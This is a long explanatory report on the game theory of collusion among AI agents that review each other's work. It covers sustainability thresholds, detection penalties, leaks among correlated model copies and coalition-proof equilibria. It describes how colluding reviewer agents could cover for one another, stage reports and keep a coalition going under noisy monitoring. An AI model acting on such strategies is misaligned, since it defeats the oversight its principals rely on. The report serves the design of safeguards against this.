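# Coalitions among AI agents in repeated games: how hard mass defection is to sustain, and what separating roles does to it

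## What it means for AI agents to collude, defect and form a coalition

Collusion among AI agents is coordinated behaviour by two or more AI systems that breaks their operators' rules, or that harms those operators or third parties. Economists have long studied collusion among people, especially in cartels, where firms agree to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Collusion among AI systems also matters for safety, because many proposals for keeping these systems safe have one check the work of another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that several of these proposals rely on the systems not cooperating. A reviewer that covers for the author offers no protection, and it may do harm, because people trust work that has passed review.

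### Agents, principals and what stands in for incentives

An AI agent is a program that acts repeatedly on its surroundings through tools and keeps some memory of what happened. Most current agents have a large language model at their core. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The model plans, while the software around it turns the model's text into actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and feeds the results back. Simpler learning programs, such as those that set petrol prices, run in a similar loop, and much of the older research on collusion is about them.

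One specification can run as many instances at once, each with its own context. Each instance counts as a separate agent, so ten copies of one model reviewing each other's code are ten agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it is supposed to act for. Agents may share a principal, as when one company runs both the agent that writes code and the agent that approves it, or they may serve rivals, like the pricing agents of two shops. Deliberately connected agents are still fairly unusual in business. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, the main exception was coding tools, in which one agent starts several workers and gives each a part of the job.

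Game theory requires knowing what every player gains from every outcome. For a firm, that is roughly profit, but for a language model it is much less clear. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, doubt that such models have coherent and consistent preferences. Researchers therefore use substitutes for a model's gains.

An AI agent's incentives can come from three sources. The first is the training reward, a score on the model's attempts that the training process uses to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, the model no longer receives the score but keeps the disposition that training produced. The second is the objective in the agent's prompt. In one condition of the audit in *Colosseum* (Nakamura and colleagues, 2026), the prompt tells certain agents that they belong to a secret coalition and should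 maximise its joint reward. The third is feedback during the task. *PROVE* (2026) has two agents solve separate problems over a series of rounds and judge each other's answers. After each round, both agents see a score that awards 10 points for every verdict that matched the truth. This score is separate from the training reward, which fixed rules compute from the record of the run.

These substitutes can conflict. An agent may have learned in training to agree with others, but have instructions in its prompt to catch its partner's mistakes. So a payoff number for an AI agent is a simplified measure of the outcomes that training, instructions and feedback push it towards, and doesn't imply that the agent wants them. Reid and colleagues give a similar warning about the word "colluding", which they use to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects without claiming human-like intent.

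### Two opposite meanings of "defect"

In writing on cartels, to defect is to leave the group. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) use the word this way in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. They explain that competition authorities like sealed-bid auctions because a cartel member can defect by secretly bidding below the agreed price, which benefits the customer, and the other members will not find out at once.

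A coalition is two or more agents that coordinate their actions for a shared gain. In a cartel, a member defects by breaking with the coalition, for instance by reporting it or undercutting its price. The worry about AI agents is usually mass defection, in which many agents abandon their principal's task or rules together and the coalition holds. "The agents defected" could therefore mean either that a coalition collapsed or that it succeeded. To avoid this ambiguity, this report calls the cartel sense betrayal.

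### The reporting game

Suppose two agents, A and B, check each other's work. Each can either collude, which means cutting corners and approving the other's cut corners, or stay honest, which includes reporting the other agent if it colludes. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B colludes | B stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| **A colludes** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
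| **A stays honest** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two honest agents get 1 each. Two colluding agents get 2 each, because they save effort and nobody complains. If only one colludes, the other reports it and collects 3, and the colluder gets nothing.

Somebody has to provide the payoff of 3 for betrayal. Competition authorities do so through leniency, meaning immunity or a lower fine for a cartel member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the European truck cartel, which the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. The manufacturer MAN had revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion euros, while other members that cooperated got only reductions. They propose the same approach for AI agents, with the first to report keeping or improving its reward. If a principal offers nothing for reporting, the payoff falls, and the temptation to betray may disappear.

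A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no single player gains by changing its own. When A and B meet only once, mutual collusion is not an equilibrium, because either agent could switch to honesty and get 3 instead of 2. Mutual honesty is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to colluding would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium of the single round, although both agents would be better off if they both colluded. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual collusion, the outcome usually called cooperation, is bad for the principal.

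The test checks one agent at a time. A and B could each gain by moving from honesty to collusion *together*, and the stricter coalition-proof equilibrium accounts for such joint moves.

Most agents that work together meet more than once, and this changes the analysis. In a repeated game the same players face the same table round after round, and each can let its next move depend on what happened before. To compare payoffs at different times, game theorists use a discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next period's payoff counts against this period's. A higher δ means a more patient player. A payoff of 2 in every round, for ever, is then worth

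2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

Now suppose each agent colludes until the other betrays it, then stays honest for good. An agent that betrays gets 3 once and 1 in each later round, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. With δ = 0.9, colluding forever is worth 20 and betrayal 12, so the agent keeps colluding. With δ = 0.1, colluding is worth about 2.2 and betrayal about 3.1, so collusion ends in the first round.

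The patient pair's agreement to collude is self-enforcing, meaning that every party prefers to keep it even though no outsider enforces it. Illicit agreements have to be self-enforcing because no court will uphold a promise to hide someone's errors. Repetition makes collusion possible but not inevitable, since staying honest in every round remains an equilibrium at any δ. The table doesn't determine which of the two equilibria a given pair of agents will reach.

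### What counts as collusion

Definitions of collusion differ in how much they require. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it as *secret* coordination against the designer's rules that benefits the colluders at others' expense. Hammond and colleagues use the term for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott and colleagues, 2023), an early general formalisation, requires neither secrecy nor intent, on the grounds that the harm is the same without them. It compares two ways of playing a game. The second is weakly collusive relative to the first if every colluder does better under it and every victim does worse, and strongly collusive if both are also Nash equilibria. If the principal joins the reporting game as a third player who loses when A and B collude, the move from honesty to collusion is weakly collusive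 in a single round. It can become strongly collusive when patient agents play repeatedly.

Rose and colleagues object that this still presupposes known payoffs. Their example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, in which the agents did not obviously benefit from coordinating, and the main concern was the harm to an outside party. They define collusion by communication and harmful action, which suits their purpose of detecting it. Their definition is less useful for working out whether a group will hold together, because that depends on what each member stands to gain by staying. That question requires us to consider payoffs, even if the estimates are rough, and the definition of collusion that fits it is coordinated behaviour by a coalition that breaks its members' assigned rules or harms the principal or third parties. Such behaviour is often secret, but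 it doesn't have to be.

Collusion is explicit when the agents communicate about it, openly or in code. It is tacit when it arises without any agreement, as agents respond to one another's past actions. The standard example of tacit collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. The algorithms could not communicate with each other, yet margins rose where competing stations used them. Hammond and colleagues give a rise of 28% in markets with two stations, citing a 2020 version of the underlying research. Reid and colleagues, citing the 2024 version, give roughly 36% for markets with two or three. Language-model agents can also collude without discussing it. In one environment where Rose and colleagues tested their detectors, the agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

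### Cooperation, shared errors and identical choices

Agents that divide up a job and share notes also coordinate for a shared gain, and their principal welcomes it. Collusion differs because it breaks a rule or causes harm, which can be difficult to see from a transcript alone. Nakamura and colleagues give an AI judge a scale on which 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation and 3 means clear coordination consistent with collusion.

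*PROVE* presents a harder case. When an agent can obtain its partner's full log of tool calls, the designers want it to check that log before accepting correct work. If it accepts the same work without seeing the log, the verdict is still right and nobody has lost anything so far. But if both agents have settled into accepting each other's work unchecked, they have already dropped the task of checking, and they will accept the first wrong answer too. On the definition above, this is collusion from the moment the habit becomes mutual, while a single unchecked verdict is only negligence.

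Agents can also fail together without coordinating. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if both are accurate overall. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both had missed. The pattern also appears in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.77, where 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. So when a reviewing agent approves flawed work, a shared blind spot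 is a serious possibility, and perhaps the first to check.

In principle, rerunning a case with the link between the agents cut can distinguish collusion from a shared blind spot, which would persist without the link. Rose and colleagues use this idea in the ideal form of their definition, which requires that removing a message would have stopped the harmful action. Because a rerun is often impossible, they fall back on correlation.

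Even the clean test can mistake conformity for collusion. Suppose one agent states a wrong answer and a second, trained to be agreeable, adopts it. Cutting the link between them would have prevented the second agent's error. The definition in *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* covers any case where dealings with other agents lead an agent to depart from its assigned role, so it would include this one if the second agent's role was to check the answer. But the two agents have not formed a coalition, because neither gains from agreeing. If they were rewarded for agreeing, the same exchange would start to look like collusion.

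Identical models raise an odd problem because they can both choose to collude without coordinating. Suppose two copies of one model play the reporting game once, with no messages and no history. Since they are copies, they will probably make the same choice, and if both collude, they land in the top left cell and each gets 2. Hammond and colleagues describe a line of reasoning that recommends colluding here, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality: my opponent is like me, so it will probably choose whatever I choose, and I should pick the option that is best when both of us pick it. The argument fails in a Nash equilibrium analysis, which holds the other player's choice fixed. But the copies can both end up colluding whether or not the argument is sound.

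The damage to the principal is the same as if the copies had conspired, but calling their behavior collusion would mislead. Blocking messages would change nothing, whereas replacing one copy with a different model might. The distinction is also hard to draw, because by the second round each copy has seen what the other did, and Rose and colleagues count observing past actions as communication. Under their practical criterion, the pair could then count as colluding, but not under the stricter causal one if the copies would have acted the same way without seeing each other's actions.

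When agents do coordinate, the risk to a principal depends on three questions. Can the group last when each member may gain by betraying it? Do differing incentives and separate roles break it up, or only make it harder to form? And what can anyone guarantee about a system of agents, given that a group may reach an understanding without exchanging messages?

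## When a group of agents can keep defecting together

In the reporting game, two agents keep colluding only if they are patient enough, and how patient they must be depends on three payoffs. Let h be what each agent gets per round when both are honest, c what each gets per round when both collude, and t what an agent gets in the round when it betrays the other. As before, both agents stay honest permanently after a betrayal.

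Colluding for ever is then worth c/(1 − δ) and betrayal t + δh/(1 − δ), so an agent keeps colluding if

c/(1 − δ) ≥ t + δh/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (t − c)/(t − h).

In the reporting game this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. The principal can raise the threshold by paying more for a report, but the payment needed rises quickly with the agents' patience. At δ = 0.9 betrayal is profitable only if t exceeds 11, and at δ = 0.99 only if it exceeds 101. This is because collusion brings each agent an extra 1 per round, a discounted total of 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. A bounty much larger than one round's gain may still be far too small for agents that expect to meet many more times.

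For a firm, the discount factor δ mostly reflects the interest rate, but its meaning for a language model is less obvious. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, set it through the prompt, by telling each agent over what horizon to maximise its profit. The chance of meeting again also works as a discount factor. If two agents meet again with probability 0.9 after each round, and neither cares when a payoff arrives, the calculation is the same as at δ = 0.9. An operator could therefore lower the effective δ by reshuffling the pairs, provided that an agent's new partner doesn't know how it treated the previous one.

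Collusion is also harder to sustain when interactions are less frequent, because punishment comes later and deters less. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, shows that if two firms compete only once every T periods, the threshold rises from 1/2 to the T-th root of 1/2, which is about 0.93 for T = 10. Its example is the US government's bulk buying of vaccines, which makes it more tempting to undercut rivals for each contract and delays the next one. Agents that exchange messages every few seconds can retaliate almost at once, so impatience in the ordinary sense probably won't stop them from colluding. The impatience would have to come from training or instructions that make an agent attend only to the current step.

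### Why patience is not enough to predict collusion

The general result behind this arithmetic is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) gave it its modern form in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the reporting game this minimum is 1, because an agent can always be honest and get at least that much. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, the endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its minimum.

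Constant mutual collusion, at 2 each, is one such outcome. A and B could also take turns reporting each other, for an average of about 1.5 each. Or they could collude in 60% of rounds and let A report B in the other 40%, which gives A an average of 2.4 and B only 1.2. B would accept even this deal because the alternative is 1, so a coalition can last without being fair.

The theorem shows that patient agents *can* sustain collusion, but not that they will, since constant honesty is also an equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that in real industries, too, theory identifies the possible equilibria but does not predict which one firms will reach. The sustainability condition is more useful for ruling out this kind of collusion, which can't last where the condition fails. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 1/2, the same as in the reporting game. Betrayal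 in every period is the only equilibrium when δ is below the threshold, and many others appear as soon as δ reaches it.

The threat behind the agreement also has to be credible. In the reporting game it is, because the agents punish betrayal by returning to mutual honesty, which neither would want to depart from on its own. The economist James Friedman had already shown that this threat can support any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the single round. Harsher punishments may also hurt the punishers, in which case the group must punish members who refuse to punish, or reward those who do. With more than two players, Fudenberg and Maskin's result also assumes that payoffs can vary independently enough for the group to reward the punishers without rewarding the culprit.

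All of this assumes that no round is known to be the last. Suppose A and B know they will meet exactly ten times. In round ten, they have no later rounds to consider, so both are honest. Since nothing they do in round nine can change that, both are honest in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In theory, then, a known end date prevents the coalition from defecting in any round.

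In practice, a fixed end may not prevent collusion. Fudenberg and Maskin note that anecdotes and experiments both suggest players cooperate in long games with a fixed end. A little doubt about the other player is enough to explain this. If A thinks there is some small chance that B will collude until betrayed, even when that isn't in B's interest, then A has a reason to collude early on, and B has a reason to look like that kind of player. They prove that in a long enough game, an arbitrarily small probability of such "irrational" behaviour can restore essentially the full range of outcomes in the folk theorem. Language-model agents have every reason to doubt each other in this way, so announcing a fixed number of rounds looks like a weak safeguard. It might only cause some betrayals near the end.

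### Larger groups

Numbers make a cartel harder to hold together. Suppose n sellers of the same good share a monopoly profit equally. Any one of them can undercut the rest slightly and take the whole profit for one period, after which a price war reduces everyone's profit to nothing. Setting the monopoly profit to 1, we have c = 1/n, t = 1 and h = 0, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold for δ is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.99 for a hundred. Each additional member reduces the share that a member earns by staying loyal and increases the share it can take from the others by betraying them. If the shares are unequal, the member with the smallest share is the first to be tempted to betray the rest. Under Ivaldi and colleagues' formula, a firm with 20% of the market in a two-firm cartel needs a δ of at least 0.8 to stay loyal.

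This result depends on the members dividing a fixed prize. If a hundred agents instead approve each other's sloppy work, and each still gets 2 from colluding, 3 from reporting and 1 from honesty, the threshold stays at 1/2, because a reporter doesn't collect the other 99 agents' gains. Even where the cartel formula applies, a threshold of 0.99 is less demanding than it looks. It corresponds to an interest rate of about 1% per period, so if a period lasts a few seconds, almost any agent that cares about the future will meet it. Keppo and colleagues found that adding sellers eventually broke up collusion between language models, but impatience need not be the reason. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that larger groups may also find it harder to agree on terms in the first place, although they add that economists have written little about this.

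### When members cannot see who betrayed them

In the cases so far, every member notices betrayal immediately. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members see only the market price. A low price may mean that a member has secretly produced too much, or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a set number of periods, then go back to colluding.

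In this equilibrium, the firms know that nobody ever cheats and that weak demand caused the low price. They fight the price war anyway, because otherwise each firm could overproduce and blame the market. Green and Porter conclude that recurring price wars may be part of how a working cartel disciplines itself, and are not evidence of failed attempts to form one. Similarly, an operator who saw reviewing AI agents switch between lenient and strict spells might think their collusion had collapsed, even though the strict spells were sustaining it.

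Noise still costs the cartel something. Ivaldi and colleagues present a version with two firms in which demand vanishes with probability μ in any period, so that a firm without sales can't tell bad luck from betrayal. Even with a permanent price war as the threat, the firms need

δ ≥ 1/[2(1 − μ)].

If μ is above one half, the firms cannot sustain collusion, however patient they are. Below that, they can deter cheating with temporary price wars that last just long enough to make it unprofitable. With δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.1, the formulas give wars of two periods, which reduce the cartel's value by about 15% compared with what it would be if everyone could see everything. With μ = 0.3, the wars last four periods and reduce the value by nearly half.

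It also matters whether members can tell *who* deviated from the group's plan. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994) prove that the full range of equilibria survives noisy observation under certain conditions, chiefly that the players have ways of playing in which one player's deviation never produces the same distribution of public outcomes as another's. A coalition can then punish the right member. For AI agents, a shared log that names the agent behind each rejected piece of work comes close to meeting this condition, while a single pass rate for the whole team doesn't. The principal therefore faces a tradeoff, because the records that help people supervise agents could also help the agents police each other. Idowu and colleagues describe the same tension in human markets, where transparency discourages corruption but lets cartel members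 watch one another's prices.

### Detection and penalties

An outside overseer changes the sums in two ways, by ending the collusion and by punishing it. Suppose that in each round A and B first collect their collusive payoffs. Then, with probability p, an overseer discovers them, fines each of them F, and keeps them honest from then on. With probability 1 − p they carry on. If V is the value of being in the coalition at the start of a round, then

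V = c + p[−F + δh/(1 − δ)] + (1 − p)δV.

In the reporting game with δ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, being honest from the next round onwards is worth 9, so V = 2 + 0.2(9 − F) + 0.72V, which gives V = (3.8 − 0.2F)/0.28. Betrayal is worth 3 + 9 = 12, assuming the agent that reports is immune from the penalty.

Without a penalty, V is about 13.6, which is more than 12, so the collusion survives. Detection only makes the future less certain, as if the agents' discount factor had dropped from 0.9 to 0.72, which is still above 1/2. To break up this pair through detection alone, the overseer would have to catch them in more than 44% of rounds. With a penalty, V falls below 12 once F exceeds 2.2, a little more than one round's collusive payoff. The formula for V has the same form as the one for noisy demand, where bad luck can also end collusion at any time.

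Immunity accounts for much of this. If the agents had no way to report each other, they would collude at any penalty below F = 5, the point where the expected fine cancels the gain over honesty. For penalties between 2.2 and 5, the pair would do better colluding than being honest, but each member would do better still by reporting the other. If the reporter had no immunity and faced the same 20% risk of a fine in the round it reports, the penalty needed to deter collusion would rise from 2.2 to about 3.1.

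The penalty also has to grow as detection becomes less likely. The following figures keep δ at 0.9.

| Chance of discovery per round | Penalty needed if agents can report with immunity | Penalty needed if they cannot report |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 5 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 20 |
| 1% | 78.2 | 100 |

At a 1% chance of discovery, the penalty has to be dozens of times what an agent earns in a round, and reporting reduces the required penalty by only about a fifth. In theory, severe penalties can make up for rare checks, but it is less clear what a severe penalty would be for an AI agent. Idowu and colleagues suggest deducting from its score, taking away its tools or communication channels, or excluding it from the system. They cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which simple learning programs set prices on rival platforms. A large enough penalty for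 pricing above the market average, built into the learning rule, reduced collusion almost to zero.

That is fairly good evidence for programs that learn from each payoff. A language model that is no longer being trained may not respond to a deduction unless its prompt or feedback makes the deduction matter. F also has to apply to something that lasts. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an agent or alter it slightly at almost no cost, and the new version may start with a clean record.

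### Leaks and the problem with copies

A coalition can also end because one member talks, whether or not that member benefits from talking. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) models this for human conspiracies. If each of N conspirators has a small chance p of exposing the secret in a given period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1%, the chance that everyone stays silent is about 90% for a group of 10, 37% for 100, and 0.1% for 700.

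The risk of accidental leaks can give members a reason to report deliberately. Suppose that a leak ends the coalition in the same way as the overseer's discovery, with no fine, and that the payoffs of the reporting game apply to every member however large the group is. At δ = 0.9, the coalition holds as long as the chance that at least one other member leaks stays below 44% per round. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking per round, the coalition can have up to 59 members. In a larger group, even a member that would never leak by accident does better to report at once, because the coalition is unlikely to last long enough to make staying silent worthwhile.

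These numbers are very sensitive to the leak rate. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. But in the later paper he uses a rate chosen to favour the conspirators, about 8 in 100 million per person per week, which gives a group of 1,000 only about a 0.4% chance of exposure in a year. He also estimated his rates from known scandals, so they leave out conspiracies that never came to light, which would have lowered them.

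The rate is also unlikely to be constant. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* draws on the philosopher Charles Pigden, who argued that we should expect a secret to come out when people lose little and gain a lot by breaking ranks. A principal that rewards reports is trying to create that situation. Idowu and colleagues propose giving the largest reward to the first agent to report and less to each one after it, which gives each agent a reason to report before the others do.

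The assumption that matters most for AI agents is that each member's silence is independent of the others'. Multiplying 0.99 by itself 700 times is valid only if this holds. Grimes simply assumes it, which may be a tolerable approximation for thousands of people in different organisations. But copies of one model share the same weights and often much of the same prompt, so whatever leads one copy to decide that a case isn't worth reporting may lead the others to decide the same.

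Suppose instead that in 90% of situations no copy would report, because the model detects nothing wrong, and in the other 10% each copy reports with probability 10%. The average rate is still 1% per copy, but a group of 700 now stays silent about 90% of the time instead of 0.1%, and adding members won't bring that below 90%. If all the copies decide alike, a group of 700 is no more likely to report than a single copy.

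We don't yet know how closely real copies resemble this example. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, which suggests correlation, although agreeing on a wrong answer isn't the same as staying silent about misconduct. Copies also see different parts of a task, and their output is usually somewhat random, so their choices are partly independent. A shared disposition can also help the principal. If training has made the model report reliably in the situation at hand, nearly every copy will report, and even a small coalition is unlikely to survive. But until someone has measured the correlation, the size of a group of copies is poor evidence that any of them will report misconduct.

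### The advantage of staying outside

A member can also leave without betraying anyone, by declining to take part while the rest carry on. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) examines an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and restrict their output, which raises the price. The firms outside the cartel sell at the same higher price without restricting their output, so they always earn more than the members. Every firm would therefore like a cartel to exist but would prefer others to form it.

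A cartel is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, after accounting for how the move changes the price. With a finite number of firms, a stable cartel always exists. The proof starts with a cartel of one and adds firms as long as the next one would gain by joining. But the stable cartel can be very small. In one worked example, the only stable size is three, in any industry with at least four firms.

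In that example with ten firms, each would earn about 33% more than under competition if all ten joined the cartel. But a firm that left while the other nine stayed would earn 57% more, so the full cartel unravels. The stable cartel of three raises its members' profits by just 2.3%, and those of the seven outsiders by 4.7%. *On the Stability of Collusion* (d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz, 1986) reaches a similar result for a different market, where the members who remain after a firm leaves an all-industry cartel compete against it as a single firm. Leaving is profitable there once the industry has at least three firms.

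Both results assume that the remaining members keep the cartel going after one leaves. If they would abandon it instead, leaving is no better than betrayal, and the earlier condition applies, so patient firms could sustain a cartel of all ten. The size of a lasting coalition therefore depends partly on whether its members can credibly threaten to end a profitable arrangement if one of them leaves.

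An AI agent benefits from staying outside a coalition only when the coalition's gains also reach outsiders. Suppose several agents work slowly so that their principal sets easier targets for everyone. An agent that works at its normal pace also gets the easier targets, without risking a penalty, so the coalition should have trouble recruiting. Free riding does little to limit a ring of agents that approve each other's work, because an agent that doesn't take part gets no lenient reviews.

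All these tests check whether one member would gain by changing course alone. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof of the basic folk theorem has the players ignore any round in which two or more depart from the plan. That is a reasonable simplification for firms that distrust each other, but agents that can talk privately, or that run on the same model, may well change course together.

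## What it means to be stable against coalitions

A stability test for agents that can change strategies together has to specify which joint changes count and who must gain from them. Game theorists have proposed several tests, and honest play in the reporting game passes some and fails others.

### Three definitions

Robert Aumann gave the first of these tests in 1959. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of agents can switch strategies together, while everyone else carries on as before, in a way that benefits every member of the group. In symbols, let σ stand for the strategies of all the agents and uᵢ(σ) for agent i's payoff. If a group S switches to other strategies τₛ, the remaining agents keep theirs, written σ₋ₛ. In the formulation of *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), σ is a strong equilibrium if, for every group S and every τₛ, at least one member i of S has

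uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τₛ, σ₋ₛ).

A member who wouldn't gain from a joint deviation has no reason to take part, so the group can't form. A group can have a single member, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

Many games have no strong equilibrium. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) notes the common criticism that the definition is too strict because it allows players unlimited private communication. That criticism is weaker for AI agents, which may exchange thousands of messages before a person reads one.

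Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) proposed the *coalition-proof equilibrium*, which only has to withstand joint moves that are themselves self-enforcing. If two agents agree on a new plan and one of them would then break it, the plan is no threat. The definition starts with the smallest game and works upwards:

- With one agent, σ is coalition-proof if it gives that agent its highest possible payoff.
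- With more agents, σ is self-enforcing if, for every group S smaller than the whole, σₛ is coalition-proof in the smaller game that S plays while the others keep to σ₋ₛ.
- A self-enforcing σ is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing σ′ has uᵢ(σ′) > uᵢ(σ) for every agent i.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006), approaching the problem from computer science, defined a *k-resilient equilibrium*. It holds if uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τₛ, σ₋ₛ) for every group S of at most k agents, every joint strategy τₛ and *every* member i. A joint move therefore violates it if even one member gains, even if others lose. This precaution is sensible when one member might pay or control the others. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) also describes a milder version, the t-strong equilibrium, which limits the group to t agents but is violated only if every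 member gains.

| Equilibrium | Size of group | Joint moves it must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | Any that benefits the agent |
| Strong | Any | Any that benefits every member |
| Coalition-proof | Any | Only self-enforcing ones that benefit every member |
| k-resilient | Up to k | Any that benefits at least one member |

*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) explains that every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, because coalition-proofness requires stability against only some of the joint moves that a strong equilibrium has to withstand. The reporting game shows why a coalition-proof equilibrium isn't always strong.

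### Applying the tests to the reporting game

Suppose A and B play the reporting game once and are both honest, and each gets 1. This is not a strong equilibrium, because they could both switch to colluding and get 2 each.

Mutual honesty is coalition-proof, however. In a game with two agents, the only groups smaller than the whole are single agents, so the self-enforcing strategies are the Nash equilibria. Mutual honesty is the only Nash equilibrium, because either colluder would rather report the other. The agents therefore have no self-enforcing alternative that both would prefer.

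This depends on how much a reporter earns. If the payoff for reporting falls from 3 to 1.5, an agent whose partner colludes does better by colluding as well, so mutual collusion becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual honesty is still an equilibrium, since colluding alone still gives a payoff of 0. But both agents prefer the collusive equilibrium, so honesty is no longer coalition-proof. Mutual collusion is also a strong equilibrium, because no cell of the table gives either agent more than the 2 each gets from colluding. To keep honesty coalition-proof in a single round, the principal therefore has to pay a reporter more than a loyal colluder earns.

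A large payment also lets the pair profit from a staged report, a problem the k-resilience test detects. A could collude so that B can report it and collect 3. The pair would then have 3 in total, compared with 2 from honesty, and if B secretly gave A half, each would end up with 1.5. This would work even if mutual collusion paid nothing. The principal can remove the joint profit by penalising the reported agent. If A gets −1 instead of 0 when reported, a staged report brings the pair only 2, the same as honesty.

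When the game is repeated, collusion becomes self-enforcing once δ is at least 1/2, even with the original payoff of 3. Both agents prefer it to permanent honesty, so permanent honesty is not coalition-proof if they can agree on a plan for the whole game.

### Whether a colluding group withstands its own subgroups

Whether honest play withstands coalitions is a separate question from whether a colluding group, once it exists, withstands its own subgroups. The principal would like honest play to withstand coalitions, but if it doesn't, the colluding group may still break up because a subgroup defects from it.

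Suppose A, B and C have gained 3 units by colluding and divide them by majority vote. An equal split gives them 1 each, but A and B can outvote C and take 1.5 each. C, now with nothing, can offer B 2 units and keep 1, which both prefer. A, now left out, can offer C an even split of 1.5 each, and C accepts.

Every split gives something to at least one of the three agents. The other two can vote to take that agent's share and divide it between themselves, which leaves both better off. Whatever the split, some pair can beat it, so the agents can keep replacing one split with another forever.

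A coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. Suppose each agent names a split, and a split takes effect if at least two agents name it. If A and B abandon the equal split for 1.5 each, neither wants to break their deal alone, since going back to C's proposal would give that agent only 1. Their joint move is therefore self-enforcing. B might later accept a better offer from C, but the definition ignores this because it considers only further moves within the group that moved. Unless the agents randomise, this voting game has no coalition-proof equilibrium. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* proves that one can also fail to exist when the agents coordinate through shared random signals, extending a result by Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston.

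An unstable split helps the principal only if the agents' quarrel over it uses up the gains from collusion or drives the agent that loses out to report the others. In every round of the quarrel, the agents are still colluding and disagree only about who gets the proceeds.

### How the threat of later punishment can hold a group together

The division problem changes when agents face it repeatedly, because a group's joint moves today affect what happens later. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) study what groups can gain in this setting.

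Their opening example has three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, and rooms that hold two. Living alone is worth 1 to each, a second-choice roommate 2 and a favourite 3. Ann's favourite is Bella, Bella's is Carol, and Carol's is Ann. If they choose only once, no pair is stable. If Ann and Bella shared, for instance, Bella and Carol would both rather live together.

Now suppose they choose every month. Ann and Bella share, and everyone understands that if Bella leaves for Carol, Ann and Carol will live together from the next month on. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 in every later month, instead of 2 throughout. Measured as an average per month, she stays if

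(1 − δ)·3 + δ·1 ≤ 2,

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. Carol still wants her to move, but a pair can form only if both members agree. Similar threats protect whichever pair forms next.

Ali and Liu describe such an arrangement as a plan that specifies what should happen after every possible history. Let Uᵢ be agent i's average payoff if everyone follows the plan from now on, vᵢ its payoff in the current period if a group makes some joint move, and Uᵢ′ its average payoff under the plan's response afterwards. The group gains by departing from the plan if

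(1 − δ)vᵢ + δUᵢ′ > Uᵢ for every member i.

A plan is a *perfect coalitional equilibrium* if no group can gain by jointly departing from it after any history, including one in which somebody has already broken the plan. Members of a group can agree on what to do now, but they can't commit to what they will do later or change what everyone expects to happen afterwards.

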